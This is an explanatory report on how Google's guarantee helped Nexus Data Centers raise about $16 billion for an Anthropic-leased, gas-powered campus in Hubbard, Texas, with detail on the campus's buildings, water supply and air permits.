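# Google's Backing of the Nexus Data Centers Campus in Hubbard, Texas, Leased to Anthropic

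## What is the deal, and how has it changed?

Nexus Data Centers, a young Texas developer, is building a data center campus outside Hubbard, a town in Hill County about 70 miles south of Dallas. The campus will have its own gas-fired power plant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has leased the campus and plans to fill it with Google's chips. Google has promised to cover Anthropic's rent and power bills if Anthropic fails to pay them, and with that backing Nexus has arranged about $16 billion from banks and private lenders.

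In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google was close to backing the Hubbard project, possibly by making construction loans itself, and put the first phase at more than $5 billion. Since late July reporters have instead described Google as a guarantor and a likely part-owner, and have named other institutions as the lenders.

Most of these terms come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The firmer evidence is a handful of press releases and some filings. CNBC's *Nexus Data Centers in advanced talks to secure $15B* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Nexus and Morgan Stanley declined to comment on the financing in July, and that Google did not immediately respond.

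### The companies

Nexus has its headquarters in The Woodlands, north of Houston, and Hubbard is its first campus. *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners to Advance Buildout*, a December 2025 press release from Nexus Data Centers, described the company's founders as infrastructure veterans who had together built more than $155 billion in projects. By March 2026, the figure in the company's standard profile had risen to $180 billion. Since Nexus has yet to finish a campus, those projects must come from the founders' earlier jobs, and a lender could not recover a loan from that past work. The December release also announced an investment of undisclosed size from Transition Equity Partners, a private equity firm founded in 2020 that specializes in energy infrastructure.

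Anthropic is the tenant. Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has at least two reasons to care whether the campus opens. It worked with the chip company Broadcom to develop the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Anthropic plans to run there, and it is a large investor in Anthropic. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion more (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan*).

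Morgan Stanley, the New York investment bank, leads the group of banks that supplies most of the money. Eagle Point Credit Management, of Greenwich, Connecticut, is a private credit manager, which lends its clients' money directly to companies. Eagle Point said in March that it managed $14 billion. It was lending to Nexus well before the big banks began lending.

### Borrowing on someone else's credit

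A developer has to raise most of the money for a data center long before it opens and starts earning rent. A large, established company can borrow against its whole business, but Nexus has no finished campus to borrow against and in August still had no credit rating. Its lenders therefore use project finance. They lend against a single project, are repaid from its income, and hold its assets as security, with no claim on the owner's other assets. Usually a separate company owns the site and its contracts, which keeps the project's debts apart from the owner's other business.

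Under that arrangement, the lease matters more than the developer. If a dependable tenant has signed for ten or fifteen years, lenders can estimate the project's earnings and lend against them. The lease is worth much less to lenders if the tenant might not last.

Anthropic falls between the two. By May 2026 its annualized revenue (roughly one month's sales times twelve) had passed $47 billion, up from around $9 billion when the year began, according to the research group Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that fast growth is not the same as a long record of steady cash flow. Lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a change in technology, competition or regulation. *Who is really risking their cash on Anthropic's Texas data center?* (Boolchandani, 2026) stresses that Anthropic also has no public credit rating. Google has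 an investment-grade rating, which means that the rating agencies consider default unlikely.

This is the reason for the guarantee, or backstop, which is one company's promise to pay what another owes if the other does not. For the rent it covers, the lenders can rely on Google's finances instead of Anthropic's. Google does not have to pay any cash when it signs.

Nexus's early borrowing gives some idea of the terms it could get without Google's backing. Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing* cites a Securities and Exchange Commission filing that lists a secured loan from Eagle Point to a Nexus affiliate, Nexus Apex Holdings, as of 31 December 2025. The interest rate was 11 percentage points above SOFR, the standard benchmark for dollar loans. That is a high rate, though early loans to developers are usually expensive, and nobody had yet reported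 any role for Google.

A separate deal that finances TPUs for Anthropic offers a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI found that investors there accepted 5.75% on a large block of debt with Broadcom's guarantee and wanted 8.5% on the block without it. Investors in the guaranteed block are also repaid first, so the guarantee alone explains only part of the gap. Bloomberg's sources described a similar effect at Hubbard but gave no figures. As retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026), they said the financing went unusually smoothly once Anthropic had won the main tenancy in a competitive bid and Google had agreed to back the deal.

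Most of the bank money is a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term debt. There is also a revolving credit facility, which the borrower can draw on up to a limit, repay, and draw on again. The banks plan to have bond investors take over the bridge loan, probably through high-yield bonds. These bonds, also called junk bonds, are rated below investment grade and pay more interest because default is more likely.

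Lenders are also repaid in a set order: senior debt first, then mezzanine debt, and both before the owners receive anything. Mezzanine lenders charge a higher rate for the extra risk. A HoldCo loan goes to the company that owns the project company, so its lenders depend on what is left after the project's own lenders have been repaid.

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a user generates on its own site instead of drawing from the public grid. A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular plant, and Anthropic has such contracts at Hubbard alongside its leases. Power is measured in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW), and 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Figures in coverage of data centers can be confusing because reporters often don't specify whether they refer to what the power plant can generate, what the whole site consumes, or what the computers alone consume.

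### What the Financial Times reported in March

On Friday 27 March 2026 the Financial Times, in *Google nears a deal to help finance Nexus Data Centers' Texas campus*, reported that Google was about to deepen its partnership with Anthropic by backing the site. Its sources were people familiar with the matter. The Energy Mag's *Google Backs $5B Texas Data Center for Anthropic, Deepening AI Infrastructure Push* passes on the main particulars:

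- The first phase could cost more than $5 billion.
- Google was expected to offer construction financing, and banks were competing to arrange debt by the middle of the year.
- The site covered roughly 2,800 acres and was already under construction, with early debt from Eagle Point.
- It would have about 500 MW of capacity by late 2026 and might eventually grow to 7.7 GW.

Alphabet's involvement would, on this account, bring down the cost of borrowing. Neither Google nor Anthropic had commented publicly.

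The part about loans later changed, so its original wording matters. The Energy Mag reported that Google was "expected to offer construction financing". Telecom Live's *Google nears massive financing agreement for Anthropic's 500-megawatt data center project* reported less firmly that Google would settle its backing in the coming weeks and that this "could include" construction loans. The Financial Times' own headline described Google as helping to finance the campus, which would fit a guarantee as well as a loan. The March story was therefore probably less definite about Google as a lender than the shorter versions that followed.

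The March story's target of 500 MW by late 2026 also looks out of date, because Octus found Texas building filings from June that put completion of the first building at October 2027. It is also unclear from accounts of that story whether the 500 MW meant generation, site load or computing load. The 7.7 GW figure is an ambition for the whole site over many years, and the financing Nexus has arranged so far is for a first phase. Sources also differ on the acreage. Eagle Point gave a figure of about 2,900 acres in a statement two weeks before the Financial Times story, while Boolchandani gives 2,000.

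Hubbard is also easy to confuse with Goodnight, Google's own campus under construction in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle about 30 miles southeast of Amarillo. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) describes six buildings and a proposed gas plant outside a town coincidentally named Claude. Google took control of that site from a different developer, Crusoe, through a lease financing led by Bank of America. Goodnight is unrelated to Nexus and the Hubbard loans.

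### From loans to a guarantee

The first sign of a different arrangement, with support for the tenant's lease rather than a loan to the landlord, came in June and concerned Anthropic's leases in general. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 11 June that Anthropic had reached over a dozen preliminary lease agreements for American data centers, which together would supply more than 1 GW. Anthropic had also discussed getting Google's financial support to secure the leases, according to Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*.

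The Wall Street Journal reported the terms of the Hubbard deal on 30 July. Nexus was in advanced talks to raise $15 billion from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley, through a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility. Google had agreed to guarantee billions of dollars of Anthropic's obligations under four leases and under power purchase agreements with a 1.6 GW on-site plant. In return, Google would get a stake of about 20% in the data center and power project. These details appear in a Reuters summary, which Dunya News published as *Google backs $15bn Texas AI data centre project for Anthropic* (2026). Newsquawk's *Banks in talks to lend USD 15bln for Anthropic data centre* attributes the information about the guarantees to people familiar with the matter. CNBC confirmed the talks the same day, though quite possibly through the same circle of sources.

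Within a week the Financial Times ran a follow-up headlined "Banks to offload $15bn of debt for Anthropic data centre backed by Google", which datacenterfervor (2026) listed in *8.5.26*. Banks normally pass bridge loans on to bond investors, as Boolchandani explained, so the news was less alarming than the headline suggests. Octus had already heard from a source that bonds or loans would replace the bank debt in the fall. The more important detail in the Financial Times story, according to Boolchandani, was that Google's guarantee starts only once the data center is built and running.

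On 19 August, Eagle Point announced that it had been a lead investor in a HoldCo loan to a Nexus subsidiary that completed the financing of the campus's first phase. Nexus had therefore reached its final investment decision, the point at which a developer commits to build. w.media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus' hyperscale campus* (2026) quotes Nexus's chief executive, Ivan Van der Walt, thanking Eagle Point for four financings in all.

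Bloomberg's sources put this loan at roughly $1.3 billion and the whole package at roughly $16 billion. *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) calls Eagle Point the largest single investor in the loan, which means that others put in money too. Several headlines were less exact and said Eagle Point was lending the entire $1.3 billion.

| Date | What emerged | Basis |
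|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Eagle Point starts with a plan for a loan of about $150 million, secured on the Hubbard land | Unnamed sources (Bloomberg, via 凤凰网) |
| December 2025 | Transition Equity Partners invests in Nexus | Company statement (Nexus Data Centers) |
| 31 December 2025 | Eagle Point holds a secured loan to Nexus Apex Holdings at SOFR plus 11 points | Public filing (via Octus) |
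| 12 March 2026 | Eagle Point announces its second secured loan; both run to nine figures | Company statement (Eagle Point) |
| 27 March 2026 | Google nears a deal to back the campus, perhaps with construction loans; first phase above $5 billion | Unnamed sources (Financial Times, via The Energy Mag and Telecom Live) |
| 30 July 2026 | Banks in talks to lend $15 billion; Google to guarantee rent and power payments and receive about 20% | Unnamed sources (Wall Street Journal, via Dunya News) |
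| 19 August 2026 | HoldCo loan completes first-phase financing | Company statement (Eagle Point, via w.media) |
| 19 August 2026 | HoldCo loan of about $1.3 billion; package of about $16 billion | Unnamed sources (Bloomberg, via Dina) |
| 19 August 2026 | Nexus may sell high-yield bonds later in the year to refinance the bank debt, but needs a credit rating first | Unnamed sources (Bloomberg, via 凤凰网) |

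The financing hardly grew when the figure rose from $15 billion to $16 billion in August, since the $15 billion from the banks and the $1.3 billion HoldCo loan add up to about $16 billion. Between July and August, talks turned into a commitment.

The big increase came earlier, between March and July, and is harder to explain. The July package covered four leases and a 1.6 GW power plant, but the accounts of the March story do not specify what the $5 billion was meant to cover. It may have excluded the plant or some of the buildings, or the project may have become larger and more expensive. The $16 billion figure is no longer extraordinary. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a $30 billion package for a single data center would have been unprecedented five years ago and is now one of many.

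### Did Google ever lend?

No account of the July and August financing describes Google as a lender to Nexus. The Wall Street Journal and CNBC named a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley, Bloomberg added Eagle Point and its fellow investors, and all of these stories describe Google as backing Anthropic's payments. Octus mentioned Google "reportedly providing construction financing", but only when summarizing the March report. The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop* says the guarantee lowers the lenders' risk without requiring Alphabet to fund the full cost of construction.

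Google comes closest to describing its own part in the Financial Times' *Inside Google's $200bn Wall Street finance machine for Anthropic*, an August feature on the wider effort to house and finance TPUs for Anthropic. "This is each of us putting our balance sheet to work," an unnamed Google executive told the paper, explaining that Google was doing so for the data centers and Broadcom for the chips. Alphabet's quarterly filing broadly supports this. According to The Energy Mag, it put the company's maximum exposure from data center backstops at $43.8 billion on 30 June, up from $16.9 billion six months earlier. That total covers many sites, so it confirms that Google writes guarantees of this kind but not the terms at Hubbard.

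Press accounts differ on what Google guaranteed. According to the July reports, it guaranteed Anthropic's rent and power payments, while the August reports, which go back to Bloomberg, say it guaranteed the senior debt itself. The difference matters because a guarantor of the debt would owe the lenders money even if the campus never opened and no rent ever fell due. The July version is safer to rely on because it is more detailed and fits the Financial Times' report that the guarantee begins only on completion. The August description of a debt guarantee is most likely shorthand for the same arrangement.

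The change of role affects who could lose money and when. A construction lender pays out while the buildings go up and can lose that money if they never open, whereas a rent guarantor pays only if the tenant defaults after the rent has started. If the July terms hold, the banks, Eagle Point's group and the bond buyers would bear the risk of a late or unfinished campus, which Google's guarantee would not cover, although Google could lose some of the value of its stake as a part-owner.

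Google may have considered a loan in the spring and then found that a guarantee was enough, or the Financial Times' sources may have been describing just one of several options. Google may also have made a small or early loan that went unreported, but the bank debt and the HoldCo loan already account for the whole $16 billion.

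## What is being built at Hubbard, and when could it open?

Google's guarantee reportedly starts only once the campus is running, so the construction schedule matters to everyone with money in the project. The best public record of that schedule is a pair of building registrations that a consultant filed with the state for Nexus in June 2026.

### The registered buildings

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for the first building, HB1, lists a floor area of 491,378 square feet and an estimated cost of $400 million. Work was scheduled to start on 6 January 2026 and finish on 29 October 2027. The department's entry for a second building, HB2, lists the same floor area and estimated cost, with work scheduled from 30 June 2026 to 5 January 2028.

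Texas uses these registrations to check that new buildings are accessible to people with disabilities. The costs and dates are Nexus's own estimates, and they appear rough. Both buildings have the same round price, even though HB2 had no design firm yet (HB1 has HDR Engineering). HB2 is also scheduled to take 18 months, compared with almost 22 for HB1. That could be realistic if Nexus reuses HB1's design and site work, but it leaves less room for delays.

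The registrations don't confirm that Anthropic is the tenant. Both list the tenant as "Not Assigned" and add only that the tenant is not funding construction. Gaps like this are common in Texas. *Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026) reports that developers can use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to keep details of their deals from the public, and that even state officials want more openness. Nexus, however, registered the buildings under its own name.

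In February 2026, before county commissioners voted on a tax zone for the project, the plan was for four data center buildings of 400,000 square feet each, plus a power plant, according to the Lakelander, a local news outlet. Four buildings would fit the four leases that the Wall Street Journal reported in July, but each registered building is about 23% larger than the February figure. Nexus may have enlarged the design, or the earlier figure may have been approximate or left out support space.

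Much less is public about the other two buildings. Baxtel's industry directory page, *Nexus*, lists only HB1 and HB2 on this campus. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, lists a Building 4 that would open in 2029, with a floor area of 491,378 square feet that Cleanview probably carried over from the registered buildings.

### How big is the site, and how much power would it use?

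Published figures range from 742 to 2,900 acres for the land and from 500 MW to 7.7 GW for capacity. Some are older than others. The 600 MW figure, for example, dates back to 2025 and appears in w.media's *Nexus Data Centers to develop a new sustainable AI data center* (2025). Oladimeji (2026) still cited it as the earlier target the following June, in *Nexus DC Files Application for Dallas Data Center Project*.

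| Figure | Who gave it | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| 742 acres | Baxtel | The lot on which HB1 stands |
| 2,000 acres | Lakelander | The campus as Hill County discussed it |
| 2,800 acres | Financial Times | The whole site, perhaps with land for later phases |
| 2,900 acres | Eagle Point | The data center and energy campus that its loans support |
| 500 MW | Financial Times | A first phase; generation or load unclear |
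| 600 MW | w.media | The campus as Nexus proposed it in 2025; generation or load unclear |
| 1.6 GW | Wall Street Journal | Generation at the on-site gas plant |
| 7.7 GW | Financial Times | A possible final size, with no date |

The smallest land figure, 742 acres, is for a lot that could be part of a 2,000-acre campus. The gap between 2,000 and 2,900 acres may come from a neighboring site. Baxtel reports that Nexus holds land for a second campus, called Bastion, a little over a mile north of HB1. Eagle Point may have counted that land, which could explain most of the gap, but this is a guess because Baxtel gives no acreage for Bastion. No public source explains the 100-acre difference between the Financial Times' figure and Eagle Point's, though one of them may be rounded.

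The acreage is a poor guide to how much computing Nexus will build. Four single-story buildings the size of HB1 would cover about 45 acres. The power plant, ponds and roads need space too, but most of the land would be left for expansion.

The capacity figures are harder to reconcile. The two lower figures could agree if 500 MW covers only the computers and 600 MW also includes cooling and other overheads, which would then take a sixth of the total power. But no source describes them this way, and they come from separate reports several months apart.

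Neither figure fits easily with a 1.6 GW plant. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, but hardly a gigawatt of them for a 500 MW load. More likely, the first phase grew, or the March figure covered only some of the buildings. Cleanview lists Buildings 2 and 4 at 400 MW each. Four buildings of that size would total exactly 1.6 GW, so Cleanview may have divided the plant's output by four. If so, the 400 MW is each building's share of the generation, not the power its computers need.

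The 7.7 GW figure is less well supported than its appearance in several databases suggests. Cleanview lists an "expansion" at Hubbard with no opening date, but its 7,200 MW capacity is just 7.7 GW minus the first 500 MW. Nexus has registered two buildings, and at 400 MW each it would need about nineteen to reach 7.7 GW.

### Could any of it open in 2026?

The registered dates put HB1's completion ten months after the March target of 500 MW by the end of 2026, and HB2's a year after it. Cleanview also lists a 500 MW first phase for 2026, but this appears to be the March figure repeated rather than independent evidence.

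The end of 2026 was never a realistic date for Anthropic to begin using 500 MW of computers at Hubbard. On Cleanview's numbers, that would have required more than one full building less than a year after work on HB1 was due to start. The original claim would be easier to defend if it meant that some computers could start before the whole building was finished, since developers often open a data center one hall at a time, or if the 500 MW referred to generators rather than computers.

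HB1 will more likely open in late 2027 and HB2 in early 2028. If Cleanview is right, the last of the four buildings will follow in 2029. Even these dates depend on the gas plant being ready in time. Nexus told the county in February that it had state permits for the plant, but Baxtel lists the air permit as pending.

There is little public evidence of progress at the site. Nexus Data Centers announced in its December 2025 press release that construction at Hubbard had begun that year. The Lakelander reported in February that site preparation had been going on since November. By both accounts, work began before HB1's registered start in January, which makes sense if crews had to clear and level the land first.

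Later evidence comes mostly from project directories, which disagree. Baxtel still listed HB2 as under construction in November 2026, and its HB1 page gives the same status. Data Center Map's *Nexus Hubbard Campus* listed the whole campus as "Planned" in August, months after the first reports of site work. Such directories rely heavily on filings and press reports, so "under construction" may mean only that a registered start date has passed. The picture on Baxtel's page is a Nexus rendering, not a photograph.

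Dated satellite images or a contractor's progress report would show much more about construction progress, but the registrations don't name a general contractor. The August financing is indirect evidence that the project is progressing, because lenders normally have engineers review the plans and the site before committing to loans this large. It also means Nexus funded construction with much smaller loans in the first half of 2026, and the heaviest spending probably began only after August.

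### Why do the buildings cost so little?

At $400 million each, the two registered buildings would cost $800 million and all four would cost $1.6 billion. Nexus has arranged about $16 billion, ten times the four-building total. A building registration covers only part of what a data center developer has to buy, so the gap is not necessarily suspicious.

The power plant is probably the largest omission from the declared costs. The registrations describe each project as a data center "with site improvements", meaning a building and the grounds around it. At an illustrative $2,000 per kilowatt, the 1.6 GW plant would cost $3.2 billion, twice the declared cost of all four buildings.

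The HB1 figure may also leave out the equipment inside the building. A data center needs transformers, switchgear, batteries, pumps and chillers, and developers sometimes register this work separately from the building itself. In September 2025, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation registered $470 million of interior work for the owner of a data center building in Hutto, a town near Austin. A few weeks earlier, it had registered another $125 million for the tenant's part of the same building, including the electrical bars that carry power to the computer cabinets. Those two jobs alone total $595 million, about one and a half times the HB1 figure.

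Nexus may register similar work later, or it may be buying the equipment itself. In December it described its new investment as a way to "lock in critical equipment", which suggests it was ordering some of the equipment directly, well before it registered any buildings.

Declared costs are also unreliable. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists the interior of a different Hutto data center, with two data halls in a 503,000-square-foot building, at $900,000, which can't be the full cost of fitting out the halls. It also lists a 280,000-square-foot data center in Haskell County at $350 million, or $1,250 per square foot, compared with $814 for HB1. With this much variation, the Hubbard figures can't show whether $16 billion is too much or too little.

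Interest during construction takes a further share. If Nexus drew the $14 billion bridge loan evenly over two years at 7%, a rate between the two on the TPU deal that Epoch AI described, the average balance would be $7 billion and interest would total about $1 billion. Bank fees, reserves for overruns and the repayment of Eagle Point's earlier loans could add to that.

The $16 billion probably doesn't include the computer chips, since Anthropic's TPUs have separate financing. Nexus has not published a budget, so outsiders can't tell how it divides the money among the buildings, the equipment and the plant.

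### Cooling and water

The campus's water use will depend mainly on how Nexus cools it. Evaporative cooling needs a constant supply of new water, while closed-loop systems recirculate the same water and use far less. Nexus has promised "advanced cooling technologies that minimize water usage" but has not given a design or an estimate of annual demand.

Nexus has been more specific about its water supply. According to the Lakelander, it plans to collect rainwater in retention ponds and to take up to 100,000 gallons a day of treated effluent from Hubbard's wastewater plant. It also has a backup groundwater well, which the local groundwater district has approved. Jerry Schafer, who handles regulatory affairs and community outreach for Nexus, told a town hall in November 2025 that rain would be the main source and that studies showed the site would capture 2 billion gallons a year.

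The figure of 2 billion gallons looks too high. Spread over 2,000 acres, it is about 37 inches of water, roughly what this part of Texas gets in a normal year. Nexus would have to catch nearly all of that rain, including what usually soaks into the soil or evaporates. Even on 2,900 acres, it would have to catch about two thirds. The studies may have estimated how much rain falls on the site rather than how much Nexus could store and use.

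The effluent would supply at most 36.5 million gallons a year, less than 2% of the 2-billion-gallon rainwater figure. The campus may need much less than 2 billion gallons, so it won't necessarily run short. But if the ponds ran low in a drought, Nexus would probably have to rely on the well.

The most unusual proposal is to make water from air. AirJoule Technologies builds machines with a coating that absorbs moisture from the air. Heat then releases the moisture as vapor, which condenses into distilled water. Data centers and gas plants give off a lot of waste heat, which could in principle run these machines cheaply.

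w.media reported in December 2025 that Nexus had advanced the idea through a water purchase agreement with AirJoule, following a memorandum of understanding that June. Under agreements of this type, as AirJoule Technologies describes them, AirJoule owns and runs the machines and the customer pays for the water delivered. A headline about an agreement therefore doesn't show that anyone has ordered equipment.

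The two companies also share a backer. AirJoule's executive chairman founded and runs Transition Equity Partners, the firm that invested in Nexus that same December, according to *Pat Eilers*, a biography on AirJoule Technologies' website. This makes Nexus's interest weaker evidence of demand for the technology than an order from an unconnected customer would be.

AirJoule tested a machine in Hubbard from September to December 2025, with Nexus and the city as partners. AirJoule Technologies announced at the time that the heat would come from a municipal geothermal well, so the trial didn't show how the machine would work with heat from a data center.

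Since then AirJoule has treated Hubbard as a finished demonstration. In March, on AirJoule Technologies' *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), an executive listed it among the company's "proof-of-value" trials, which come before AirJoule and a customer settle commercial terms. The company's plans for 2026 included a data center in Europe and customers in the Middle East, but the executives didn't mention Nexus. They acknowledged that desalination costs five to ten times less to operate, and pitched AirJoule for places where the obstacle is permits or the time needed to build a water supply.

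AirJoule Technologies' current project list, *Deployments and case studies*, still includes only the 2025 trial at Hubbard. The first of the larger machines that most data center customers want left the factory for Denmark in September 2026.

The AirJoule plan is therefore best treated as announced but not firmly contracted. Neither company has published a volume, a price or a delivery date for the campus. Nexus doesn't seem to be counting on the plan. When residents asked about water at the February hearing, its representatives named rainwater, effluent and the well.

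## How would the campus power itself?

Nexus plans to generate all of the campus's electricity on site from natural gas, with no connection to the public grid. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the plant would have a capacity of 1.6 GW. Texas has approved less than a third of that, according to the Cleanview newsletter *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). The rest depends on a second air permit, which was still pending in mid-November 2026.

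### From the pipeline to the computers

Gas would arrive by pipeline and burn in engines and turbines, both of which Baxtel lists at Hubbard, along with battery storage. Gas engines work like very large car engines, with pistons that turn a generator. Gas turbines are closer to jet engines, in which hot gas spins a set of blades.

More is publicly known about the engines than the turbines. Thomas reports that Nexus has a permit for 24 engines from the German manufacturer Everllence, totaling about 490 MW. Everllence (2026) announced an order for 24 gas engines, totaling 480 MW, from an American data center that will operate entirely off-grid. Everllence didn't name the customer, but the details match closely enough that it is very probably Nexus. The company planned to deliver the engines in two phases, starting in mid-2026.

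The order also helps explain the Financial Times' March figure of 500 MW by late 2026. The engine plant is almost exactly that size, and engines arriving from mid-2026 could start running around the end of the year. The first building isn't due for completion until October 2027, so the 500 MW was probably generating capacity, not computing load.

Batteries cover the shortest gaps between supply and demand. Demand from AI computers can jump or fall within seconds as large jobs start and stop, and engines and turbines have trouble adjusting that quickly. Batteries can also carry the load if an engine or turbine fails, until a spare starts. Everllence says these engines start in less than five minutes. Diesel generators are the last resort if the gas supply fails, and Data Center Map reports that Nexus has applied to install them.

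The Hubbard campus would have no utility connection, unlike sites usually described as "behind the meter", which have one as well as their own generators. Nexus told regulators that the plant won't be "physically interconnected with any utility", Thomas reports. The Energy Mag wrote more loosely that the campus could avoid "relying entirely on a grid connection", but Nexus's statement to regulators is better evidence.

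### Why not use the grid?

A private power plant adds billions of dollars to the cost of a campus this size, which developers accept mainly to save time. Nexus wants its first building finished next year. *The Great Power Secession*, by the environmental lawyer Tracy Hester (2026), puts the queue of large users waiting to connect to the main Texas grid at more than 56 GW, and the time needed to expand transmission at five to seven years.

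In August 2026 the governor paused new grid connections for data centers, which could mean an "indefinite delay", according to a law firm's note quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *NRG Nears 1.2-GW Hyperscaler Deal Amid Texas Data Center Pause* (2026). Nexus already had its engine permit, so the pause can't explain why Nexus chose engines, but it makes switching to the grid less practical.

Being off the grid also frees a developer from some new obligations. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator order large users to cut consumption or run their own generators during an emergency. Hester adds that a draft state rule would require developers to post $50,000 of financial security per megawatt. That would be $50 million for a 1 GW campus, which is small compared with the $15 billion bank financing for Hubbard, so this requirement probably matters much less than the wait.

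An off-grid campus can't use the grid as a backup, so it needs enough spare generators to keep running through breakdowns and maintenance. It also still depends on the gas network. During the February 2021 freeze in Texas, gas supplies failed at the same time as many power plants. Spare turbines wouldn't help in a similar shortage, and batteries typically last only a few hours, so the campus would have to run on diesel or shut down computers.

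### Why build 1.6 GW?

The computers at Hubbard will probably use much less than 1.6 GW. Some machines will be idle or under repair at any time, and cooling takes part of the output. Turbines also produce less on hot days because hot air is thinner, and cooling needs the most power on those days.

GW Ranch, an off-grid campus planned in West Texas, would have 7.65 GW of gas generation to deliver a little over 5 GW, according to tED Magazine's *Massive Texas Data Centers Spark Construction of Gas Power Plants*. That is about 1.5 GW installed for each gigawatt supplied. At the same ratio, Hubbard's 1.6 GW would support a site load of about 1 GW. If cooling and other overheads took a sixth of that, roughly 850 MW would be left for the computers. This estimate is rough because GW Ranch also plans large batteries and solar panels, and Nexus has not published its expected load.

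The margin also depends on the size of each machine. Fifty 20 MW engines could supply 1 GW, and five spares would add only 10% to the capacity. A developer using 300 MW turbines would need four to supply the same load, and two spares would add 50%. A mixture of engines and turbines, as planned at Hubbard, would have a margin somewhere between the two.

### Anthropic's contracts for the power

Anthropic's power purchase agreements with the on-site plant are separate from its leases. Google has reportedly guaranteed the power agreements, whose price, duration and volume aren't public.

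In contracts for a dedicated plant, the buyer often pays a fixed charge for keeping the capacity available and pays separately for the fuel it uses. Lenders like the fixed charge because it provides income even when the computers are idle. If Anthropic's contracts work this way, Anthropic bears the risk of higher gas prices. At an average load of 1 GW and 45% efficiency, each $1 rise in the price of a million British thermal units of gas would cost it roughly $65 million a year.

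The larger uncertainty is whether the plant can supply what Anthropic has agreed to buy. Thomas points out that the approved engines provide less than a third of the agreed 1.6 GW. Developers' contracts usually set deadlines and penalties for late delivery, but it isn't known what Anthropic could claim from Nexus, or whether it could withdraw from the deal.

### The air permits

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, decides whether Nexus can build the plant. Texas has no siting board for power plants and no state law requiring a general environmental review. As Hester explains, the air permit is therefore the main state approval an off-grid campus needs.

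Nexus received its permit for the 24 engines in June 2025 and has applied for a second, for up to 5.2 GW of GE turbines. This explains how Nexus could tell Hill County in February that it had permits for its plant while Baxtel listed the permit as pending. The statement may have been fair for the 600 MW campus Nexus proposed in 2025, but it left out most of the generation for a 1.6 GW plant.

The second application covers far more power than the first phase needs. If the engines count toward the 1.6 GW, Nexus needs only about 1.1 GW of turbines to reach it, and the other 4.1 GW would be for later expansion. Together, the engines and turbines would come to 5.7 GW, 2 GW short of the 7.7 GW in the March story.

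Nexus may never build that much. An energy researcher told The Texas Tribune that gas-powered campuses in Texas would grow slowly, about 100 MW at a time, and might never reach full capacity. Thomas counts about 24 GW of approved on-site gas plants for Texas data centers, but only about 3 GW of that is running or under construction.

The governor paused data center permits in September and TCEQ resumed approvals in mid-November, but Thomas doesn't expect Nexus to get its second permit soon. He sees significantly more risk at Hubbard than at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, where the developer is also building ahead of a second permit. Before the pause, TCEQ had estimated that it would approve the Shackelford permit on 15 December.

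A delay wouldn't necessarily stop the first building from opening. With three of the 24 engines in reserve, the others could supply about 430 MW, leaving perhaps 360 MW for computers after overheads. That should be enough for one building if the four buildings need similar amounts of power. The second building, due in January 2028, would probably need the turbines. Turbine supply is an obstacle as well as the permit. Hester reports that waiting times for large turbines extend into the 2030s, so Nexus would need to have reserved its turbines already.

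### Major and minor permits

Texas has a slow process and a fast one for air permits. A plant with large potential emissions normally needs a major permit, which involves an environmental review, public comment and the most effective pollution controls available. A gas plant that the power company NRG has proposed elsewhere in Hill County is going through this slower process. TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit* lists three permits for it, including two under the federal program that protects areas with relatively clean air.

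Smaller sources can use minor permits, including permits by rule and standard permits. A permit by rule covers common equipment such as backup diesel generators. A standard permit sets conditions in advance for a class of plants, and a company registers to use it. In June 2024, TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary of Non-Rule Air Quality Standard Permit* (2024) proposed a new standard permit for gas-fired generators to give applicants more flexibility. Hester reports that a version for gas engines took effect in January 2025, and that companies can register under a standard permit within weeks. *Find, Track and Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Rose and Guerra, 2026) warns residents that neither kind of permit requires public notice of an individual project.

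The news organization Floodlight reported in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* that at least 38 Texas data centers had used this fast path since 2024 to get minor permits for on-site power, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators. More than half had estimated nitrogen oxide emissions just below the level that would have triggered a fuller review. The threshold was 100 tons a year, and one data center near San Antonio was allowed to emit 99.8.

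Some developers got minor permits first and later applied to build much larger plants. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, the developer got minor permits for 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators, then applied the next year for a major permit covering 41 more turbines. Bruce Buckheit, a former enforcement chief at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that splitting a project this way could violate federal policy, which requires regulators to assess a project as a whole. TCEQ responded that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

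Floodlight's article doesn't mention Nexus, and it isn't clear which type of permit the Hubbard engines received. The timing fits a standard permit, since TCEQ approved the engines about five months after the standard permit for gas engines took effect. But major permits can be quick too. Hester cites a 519 MW engine plant, slightly larger than Nexus's, that reportedly got through a full review in three weeks after the applicant paid for faster processing. The permit file at TCEQ would show which type the Hubbard engines received.

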